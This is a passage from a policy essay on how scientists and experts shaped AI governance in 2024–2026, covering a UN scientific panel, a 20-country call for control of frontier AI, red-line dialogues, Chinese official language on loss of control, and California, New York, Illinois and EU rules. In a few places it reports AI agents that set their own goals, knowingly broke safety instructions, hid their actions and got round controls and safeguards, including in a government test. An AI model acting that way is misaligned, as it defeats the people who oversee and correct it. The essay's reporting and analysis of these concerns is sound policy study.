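The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, a much wider scope than that of the 2026 International Report. It describes much the same "evidence dilemma" as the International Report, which isn't surprising, because Bengio also co-chairs the panel. A minister should therefore count agreement between the two bodies as less than two independent confirmations. The other co-chair is Maria Ressa, who had announced the red lines call. Bengio says in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause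 catastrophic harm.

Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) highlighted the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the panel's definition of AI moves designers and developers further from the systems they build than earlier OECD and EU definitions did. He thought this would encourage policies that hold nobody responsible, even though the panel had written that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment.

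In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, two months after the event. This was fast for a UN body, and was possible partly because the panel released an unedited version. The members offered two readings of the attack. The milder reading is that basic security practices "were overlooked" and safeguards need to catch up, though the panel did not say in its press release who had overlooked them. The more serious reading is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better safeguards may then fail because the agents can plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

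### The statement by 20 countries

On 21 September 2026, the day the panel released its brief, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for stronger oversight of frontier AI. The signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, William Ruto of Kenya and Lawrence Wong of Singapore. They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and wanted UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring countries together when AI passes certain thresholds of ability.

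The leaders did not promise to pass any laws, and "explore" does not commit them to building an institution. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported that the United States and China were missing, and that Britain and France weren't on the original list either. President Trump told the General Assembly that week that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Even Canada was cautious. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested the country wasn't taking a leading role internationally, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

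The signatories cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives" and incidents in which AI systems had got around safeguards and broken into real systems. It is unclear from their demands which group influenced them more. Bengio had wanted independent checks and incident reports for years, but Amodei had asked earlier that month for outside evaluators with deep access to companies.

The Security Council also heard from both groups, and it gave the outside scientist and the executives an equal hearing. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all briefed the same meeting on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such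 as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Talks between scientists can continue when governments aren't speaking. IAPS's *International AI Safety Dialogues* compares such meetings to "track II" diplomacy, in which people who don't officially represent their governments discuss problems that officials find hard to raise. Because the participants have no official role, they can concede a point without binding anyone, but their agreements have no force until an official adopts them.

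The scientists met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The best-known participants are Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Other participants include Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who both later spoke on Sanders's panel, and Gillian Hadfield, who now sits on Canada's AI council with Bengio.

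At the first meeting, Bengio wanted developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Russell added that developers who couldn't do so should not be allowed to build their systems. Altman made a similar remark to the Security Council three years later, though he described a duty for companies, while Russell wanted a prohibition.

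The scientists agreed on a list of red lines in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* justifies the list by citing how scientists and governments worked together to avoid nuclear war. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another prohibits AI that would substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) also singled out this rule. The weapons rule would be easier to apply because specialists can test how much help a model gives. The self-improvement rule depends on what counts as approval, since a company's managers could approve a training run designed by AI systems without understanding it.

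To enforce the red lines, the participants in Venice wanted developers to show their national authorities that a system would not cross them, and an international body to coordinate those authorities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggests that countries could later make access to their markets depend on compliance. This would give the rules some force even without a world regulator, but only if the countries with the largest markets took part.

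The dialogues left some traces in official texts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements in its notes. The institution that the 20 leaders wanted to explore resembles the body proposed in Venice, since both would set standards and deal with verification. But Bengio had suggested a UN agency to the US Senate in 2023, and many others have compared AI with nuclear power, so the resemblance is weak evidence that one text influenced the other.

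The dialogues' access to Chinese officials is better documented. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Organisers have an interest in reporting enthusiasm, and officials often show it to famous guests. Xue, who advises the government, gives the dialogues a more lasting connection to it.

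### What Chinese officials have written about loss of control

Six months after the Beijing meeting, China's internet regulator oversaw the release of a safety framework that included the country's first explicit official scenario of AI escaping human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how the language on this risk developed from then to July 2026. The table also includes an essay published that November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal.

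| Date | Source | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Safety framework | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
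| July 2026 | Speech by President Xi Jinping | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| November 2026 | Qiushi essay | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints |

A third version of the framework, in September 2026, also names loss of control as a risk.

In an essay published on 16 November, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website (求是网, 2026) repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs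 also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Much of the rest is about slow negotiations, American export controls and poor countries' lack of computing power. 青原 wanted safety limits that nobody may cross, but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment, and did not propose slowing AI down.

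### Scientists, models or politics

Foreign and Chinese scientists could have influenced this language. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, drawing on Sheehan, argues that intellectuals help to shape Chinese policy before the leadership settles it. The 2024 framework's concern about AI systems copying themselves matches the Beijing red line, and its drafters could have learned of the red line from Xue or from officials who met the scientists. This is conjecture, and they could also have found the concern in published research, where it was common. Xue also told Sanders's panel in April 2026 that international efforts were "fragmented", and 青原 repeated the complaint in November, but it is common among diplomats.

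Firmer evidence comes from July 2026, when an outside expert's words appeared on the website of Qiushi, a party outlet. 钟言 (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), cited the estimate of 10 to 20 per cent that Hinton had given in Shanghai in the month the dialogues met there, and presented it as the chance of AI escaping control completely. 钟言 also quoted LeCun's view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines, but sided with those who think the risk is real. The November essay, however, names no scientist.

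The models' behaviour explains the newest part of the language better. The 2024 framework described what future AI might do, whereas 青原 wrote about what frontier models were already doing. The attack on Hugging Face happened between the two, and 钟言 published an article about it eight days after the company reported it. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the controls in a British government test, so officials in Beijing could no longer treat the problem as purely American. Chinese officials had written about losing control two years before the attack, so the attack can't explain why they first worried about it.

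Politics probably explains why such a prominent party journal printed the warning, and what the warning was used to argue for. Xi's July speech gave officials "something to cite", as Sheehan puts it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, and 青原 cites it at length. Citing the danger also helps Beijing argue for positions it already held. 钟言 blamed the July attack on America's light regulation, and the November essay promotes the UN and a new AI organisation in Shanghai while criticising countries that form exclusive clubs. The essay came out three days before Xi met Trump, who afterwards said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The editors may have timed it for the meeting, but there is no public evidence that they did.

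On this evidence, the attack best explains the change in November, and Xi's speech best explains why the journal was willing to print it. The scientists are more likely to have influenced the 2024 framework, though their influence there is also the hardest to prove. Warnings from foreigners inside AI companies reached Chinese readers too. In September the state-run Global Times reported three Anthropic researchers' fears that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to a translation in *2026* (Cowhig 2026). The newspaper also dismissed Anthropic's calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic, an accusation that would be harder to make against a group that includes Yao and Xue.

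## Experts in the drafting of state and European rules

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed binding rules for frontier developers, which neither Congress nor the UN has done. The bills, letters and expert reports behind those rules are public, so readers can check how much of the experts' advice reached the final text. When a law matches experts' advice, the experts may have originated the idea or only refined somebody else's. They may also have given politicians a respectable reason for a decision those politicians already wanted to make.

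### SB 1047 and the letters

In California, a group that proposes or helps write a bill can appear on the record as its sponsor. Wiener's office listed the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, among the sponsors of SB 1047. Outside experts therefore helped originate the bill, though through a campaign group rather than a university.

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which summarises bills for senators, it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

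Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders on 7 August 2024. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it did not require a licence or government permission to train or release a model. Bengio and Russell had asked the US Senate for licences a year earlier, so they were supporting much less than they wanted. They also answered the claim that start-ups would leave the state, arguing that few could afford a $100 million model and that moving would not help because the bill covered anyone doing business in California.

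The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped start the modern boom in neural networks. She argued in Fortune (2024), the day before the professors' letter, that the shutdown requirement would "devastate the open-source community". She expected programmers to hesitate to build on a freely available model that somebody might later switch off, and university researchers and students, who depend on such models, to suffer most. Pillay and Booth (2024) noted that Li's start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.

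Researchers at seven University of California campuses also signed a statement against the bill, according to CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that opposed it too. Their objections included the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". Bengio (2024) replied to Li in Fortune nine days after her article, calling the bill a "light touch and measured first step".

In September, 228 people signed *Open Letter*, which asked Newsom to veto the bill. The first two signatories were the Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez, but company founders, investors and engineers greatly outnumbered academics. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, but he was also Meta's chief AI scientist, so he doesn't count as an outside expert here. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that employees of leading developers, along with Hinton, signed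 a statement supporting the bill, although OpenAI opposed it.

Anthropic changed the text more visibly than any of these letters did. In August, Wiener accepted several amendments that the company had asked for, and a proposed new regulatory division became a small board.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised it for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and said that any solution should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

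The open letter had called for regulation "grounded in evidence", and Newsom used similar language in his message. However, he named no academic, and businesses and members of Congress had also lobbied him. The academics probably mattered mostly as political cover. A scientist of Nobel stature had signed one letter and Li was on the other side, so Newsom could have said he was listening to scientists whether he signed or vetoed the bill.

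His stated objection also looks less decisive in hindsight, because the law he signed a year later again applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power and exempts companies with modest revenue from most of its duties.

### The governor's expert group

Newsom asked three people to lead a study of what California should do instead. They were Li; Jennifer Chayes, who runs Berkeley's college of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) described their task as helping the state develop "workable guardrails".

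Newsom had picked a prominent opponent of the bill he had just vetoed, so supporters of regulation had some reason to expect a report that recommended very little. The wider group was more balanced. Gonzalez was a senior adviser and Stoica reviewed the draft, but so did Bengio, Lessig and Helen Toner. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton sceptic, also reviewed it. The leaders published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, at least a quarter of them from business.

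*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in final form on 17 June and took no position on any bill. Its general advice was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should use developers' expertise but have their claims checked independently. In support, it cited tobacco companies, which suppressed research on their products, and oil companies, whose internal documents showed that they understood the risk of climate change. Some commenters replied that AI companies publish safety reports and cooperate much more than those industries did. The report conceded that the motives might differ, but kept the comparison.

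In its June report, the group also added that evidence of AI's ability to help novices with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had grown since the March draft. One example was Anthropic's decision in May to add safeguards to a new model. In their 2024 letter, Bengio and colleagues had predicted that rejecting basic safety measures would look like a mistake within a year, once more capable models came out. The new evidence, which appeared in a report led by one of SB 1047's opponents, made that prediction look reasonable, though it didn't prove that SB 1047 was the right bill.

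### From the report to SB 53

The Senate passed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, 37 to 0 in May 2025. At that stage it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. After the expert report came out, Wiener amended the bill in the Assembly to require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. His office said he had drawn on the report's recommendations. Because these requirements were added after the report, its influence on them is more credible than most claims of influence on a law.

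The experts' advice and the final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bil No. 53* (2025), compare as follows.

| Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | What the law left out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose risks, safety practices and pre-release tests | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model | Disclosure of how developers obtain training data and how people use their models |
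| Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Little, since the report advised starting with a narrow list of harms |
| Whistleblower protection could cover dangers that break no law | Developers may not punish covered staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Contractors, and staff whose jobs don't involve safety incidents |

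The most important omission was third-party evaluation. The report's sixth principle was that "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" are key ways to increase transparency. The legislature copied the sentence into its findings but removed "third-party evaluations". An earlier version of SB 53 had required annual outside audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped them in September. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how far those assessors were involved with each new model. A developer could apparently comply while hardly involving outside assessors at all, as long as it disclosed this.

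The legislature also ignored the report's proposal of a "safe harbor" for independent researchers. Many companies' terms of service let them ban people who probe their models for dangerous behaviour, and more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter in 2024 asking for protection. A safe harbor would have helped outside experts produce their own evidence, so its absence affects the advice they give through every other channel.

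The experts had less influence than Anthropic over which developers must comply with SB 53. They had warned against thresholds based on a developer's general size and against relying only on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The law combines the two, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserving most duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, a version of the exemption that Anthropic had proposed. The experts had allowed that a revenue test could suit a law meant to protect start-ups, so the legislature didn't flatly contradict them.

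Some of SB 53's language goes back past the California experts to the first full International Report, which listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which evidence was emerging. Bommasani and colleagues built directly on that report and repeated the list. SB 53's findings include the phrase "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", and its legal definition of catastrophic risk covers dangers of all three kinds. SB 53 leaves out large-scale job losses, which the International Report had included in the same list. This is one of the clearest examples of a law drawing on the International Report, whose language reached SB 53 through Bommasani's group. Unlike Bengio's writers, that group was free to recommend policies.

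The California group mostly refined existing proposals. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster. The group's advice moved the second bill towards disclosure and away from rules on what developers may release.

The report also made it easier for Newsom to explain why he signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. He had asked for an evidence-based approach and chosen the people to provide it, so a second veto would have been awkward. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, quoted the report in support of one provision after another, while admitting that it endorsed no bill. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He might have done so without the report, since the new bill required much less of companies and had Anthropic's endorsement.

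Support from well-known experts was not enough to pass SB 813 in 2025. The California bill would have let independent private bodies certify AI systems. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, including Russell and Lessig, backed it and called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet".

### The RAISE Act and the missing audit

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes that revived several ideas from SB 1047. Public support from Hinton and Bengio made the bill easier for its sponsors to defend, but its main ideas were already in circulation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53.

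*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that New York first passed an annual audit requirement, which negotiators "quietly stripped" after months of heavy industry influence. California also considered outside audits and removed them, while Illinois kept them.

### SB 315 in Illinois

Illinois legislators took most of SB 315 from the other two states. The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California's SB 53 does, including the thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in damage. An earlier Illinois bill had already borrowed California's sentence on the benefits of AI, changing the beneficiaries to "Illinoisans" and omitting the part about wildfires. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI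 calls this copying "reverse federalism" and wants it to produce a national standard. Experts who influence the first state's text may therefore influence the laws of several others without dealing with those states directly.

The audit clause also has precedents in earlier bills. SB 1047 would have made developers "annually retain" an outside auditor, and SB 315 uses the same phrase. Bommasani and colleagues surveyed other states in June 2025 and found that Illinois and New York were both discussing bills with annual outside audits. The idea was therefore not new to Illinois in 2026, though it still needed defending.

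Secure AI, the nonprofit that had co-sponsored SB 53, did much of this work. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, testified that three leading developers had found in their own safety tests that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI also testified for the bill, while trade groups argued that no recognised standards existed for the audits it called for. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he could see nothing in the first version to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency contributed to amendments specifying who could carry out an audit and what it should cover.

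In Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, gave his own reason for keeping the clause, which was that legislators had found both small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the work. The House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0.

Capitol News Illinois reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had backed the bill throughout, but the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #170* that OpenAI's policy team endorsed it only once it was likely to pass. If he is right, OpenAI's endorsement is weak evidence of what persuaded the legislature, though it may still have reassured the governor.

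Illinois will require large AI developers to have annual audits from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor will see unredacted documents and must not have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

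An auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, chiefly to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nobody has to judge whether the framework is adequate. The NYU centre called the requirement "relatively modest" and warned that auditors can't check vague promises, such as a statement that a company "may" consult outside experts. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI regulation, thought developers were still "mostly grading their own homework". He would have preferred minimum standards and government certification of auditors, though he doubted Illinois could run such a system.

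The audit also differs from the outside evaluation that the California experts valued, in which evaluators test the models themselves and have no commercial ties to developers. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditing firm, and the state added no safe harbour for independent researchers. The experts had strengthened the case for outside checking, but the audit clause comes from SB 1047 and from groups that kept asking for audits. On SB 315, those groups mainly refined and defended an existing idea.

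### The European code of practice

European experts had less need to persuade politicians to regulate, because the EU had already passed its AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act left most of the details of how to do this to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had to organise the code.

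In September 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Matthias Samwald, a researcher in Vienna, led the group on identifying and assessing risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on companies' internal governance. A fourth group covered transparency and copyright. Several of these people were advising California at about the same time, including two vice-chairs, Rishi Bommasani, who was a lead writer of the California report, and Anka Reuel, who was a member of its writing group.

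Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics, campaigners and copyright holders, could comment on drafts. The chairs published the first draft in November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. After each draft, they collected written comments, held meetings and decided what to change. They finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

The first draft was openly incomplete and asked participants many questions. It listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final code dropped automated research and discrimination from the list of risks that developers must always assess, leaving four. Developers must still look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, but they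 have more freedom to decide that a particular one doesn't apply. Civil rights groups objected to this change during the drafting. The chairs also condensed the safety commitments from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text.

The code kept outside evaluation, with two exceptions. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a suitable evaluator without finding one. Developers could use the second exception as an excuse, but the commitment still goes well beyond SB 53. Some of the same experts had recommended outside evaluation in California, where legislators were free to delete it. In Europe, the experts wrote the text themselves, under a law that already required testing.

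The companies had considerable influence on the code. They commented on every draft, as other participants did, and developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that these workshops gave developers privileged access. The companies' greater advantage was that signing was voluntary. If every developer had rejected the code, it would have embarrassed the AI Office, so the chairs had to keep asking what the companies would accept. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

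Developers that sign the voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the Act's binding obligations, though signing does not guarantee compliance. Those that refuse have to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Commission and the member states approved the code as adequate in August 2025. Under the Act as passed, the Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

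The chairs refined rules that European politicians had introduced, but they had more control over the details than any other experts in this section. They decided, for example, that developers should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. Bengio's own influence is harder to judge because the chairs published their drafts jointly and never said who wrote each clause.

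### The scientific panel

The Act also gives scientists a permanent role in applying the rules. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Some dangerous models will fall below any such threshold, a problem Newsom raised in his veto. The Act therefore creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who may not work for any AI provider. Its members advise the AI Office on how to evaluate models. They can also send it a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a systemic risk despite falling below the threshold, or one that presents a concrete risk across the EU.

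The Commission advertised for up to 60 panel members in June 2025. Members can formally alert the Commission to a particular model, but they can't fine its developer or withdraw it. The Commission decides how to respond, and can ask the developer for information, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, restrict it. By contrast, Bengio could only ask the UN Security Council to act, and the experts who wrote California's report had no further role once they had delivered it.

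## Experts who doubt catastrophic risk

Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead the California report, and Arvind Narayanan, who reviewed it, both doubt that governments should build AI policy around catastrophic risk. Sceptics like them have reached officials by the same routes as Hinton and Bengio, including hearings, expert panels and government posts. The sceptics disagree about regulation, and some want strict new rules for AI companies.

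Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, want governments to deal first with the harm AI companies already do. So does the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and think ordinary regulation can handle the change. Li and Andrew Ng worry most that safety rules will stop researchers from sharing and studying models. The groups overlap. Kapoor, for example, has also done influential work on open models.

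### Present harms

Gebru and Bender co-wrote a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", because they string words together from statistical patterns without understanding them. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. She is therefore a former insider when she talks about Google, but an outside expert on most policy questions.

Within days of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," published a reply. They dismissed the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary and pointed to what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They thought describing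 AI as something that might escape control lets the people who build and sell it avoid blame.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) applied similar reasoning to the companies' political influence, arguing that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. This is close to how an opponent would describe the seat-at-the-table argument. If the paper is right, officials who believe the warnings will also tend to rely on the companies for advice, though Sunak responded to them by hiring outsiders.

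The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz distrusts executives' forecasts for a related reason. In The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, she describes a prediction that AI will soon do your job as a command in disguise, because businesses will buy the product and reorganise around it if they believe the prediction.

Senators were friendly to Sam Altman when he testified in 2023. Sarah Myers West, who leads the AI Now Institute with Amba Kak, thought this showed how well private events such as his dinner with lawmakers had worked. In comments reproduced by the institute, she said executives were encouraging the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand, which she called "a convenient narrative" that moves accountability from elected officials to the industry. West had been a senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

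### West's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee

On 11 June 2026 West testified to the Senate Banking Committee about the economic risks of AI (AI Now Institute, 2026). The other listed witnesses were a lawyer for a technology trade association and fellows of two conservative think tanks (Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*, 2026).

In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, West (2026) told senators that the industry was exposing the public to financial risk "whether or not the 'AI bubble' bursts". Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $131 billion on data centres in the first three months of the year, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies were borrowing more to pay for them, partly through separate legal entities whose debts don't appear on the companies' balance sheets.

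AI companies also invest in and buy from one another. Nvidia, for example, had agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install Nvidia's equipment. OpenAI had made more than $1 trillion of such deals, so many of its suppliers would lose money at the same time if its revenue fell short. West cited an estimate by Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University that a crash could destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth. Workers would share the losses because their pension funds help finance the data centres.

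West argued that even if the companies succeed, the public will face job losses and higher prices. Wholesale electricity prices near data centres had risen by as much as 267 per cent in five years. Her evidence on jobs was weaker. Employers attributed 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, about 5 per cent of that year's job losses, and West pointed out that they have an incentive to blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway.

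She asked Congress to supervise AI financing more closely, provide relief for households and end what she considered a bailout already under way. Senators could support these measures without holding any opinion about superintelligence. One of her examples of the bailout was a $1 billion federal loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres.

On the day of the hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would address West's complaint about hidden debts by making a Treasury research office collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI. But the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) shows that they announced the bill before the hearing, and Warren had been questioning the government about an AI bailout since November 2025. West probably got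 her invitation because Warren already agreed with her. Warren's account of the session, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks of Unregulated Big Tech* (2026), put the sale of advanced chips to China first.

Other witnesses that summer also kept to problems that don't depend on superintelligence. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, warned a House hearing on frontier models and cybersecurity about government mass surveillance, according to EFF (2026). Asad Ramzanali testified before a Senate subcommittee on AI and communications networks in July (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026).

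### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world. They objected to people who treat AI as "a separate species", whether those people hope for utopia or fear extinction. They intended "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

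Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, which would give governments time to learn from smaller failures. They base this prediction on how technologies spread. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Laboratories can invent quickly, but diffusion requires people and institutions to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

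They also doubt that a developer alone can make a model safe. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would put more of the defence elsewhere, such as in software that scans incoming mail. Their main policy demand is resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage regardless of who misuses AI or how.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies. Such restrictions might help contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate power and leave everyone relying on the same few systems. Narayanan and Kapoor see little room for compromise on this. They support transparency, which is useful whether or not superintelligence is a threat. This helps explain why Narayanan and Bengio could both advise on a California report that recommended disclosure.

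Five months after publishing *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reported in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the essay had, to their surprise, become the most influential thing either had done. They were less pleased that some readers seemed to have accepted its argument because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They asked how reliable anyone's evidence could be if one product release changed their view of AI's future. Narayanan has since presented the argument at a World Bank conference, using slides with the same title as the essay. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, built an article around whether AI is normal, and The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduced the essay as "extremely influential".

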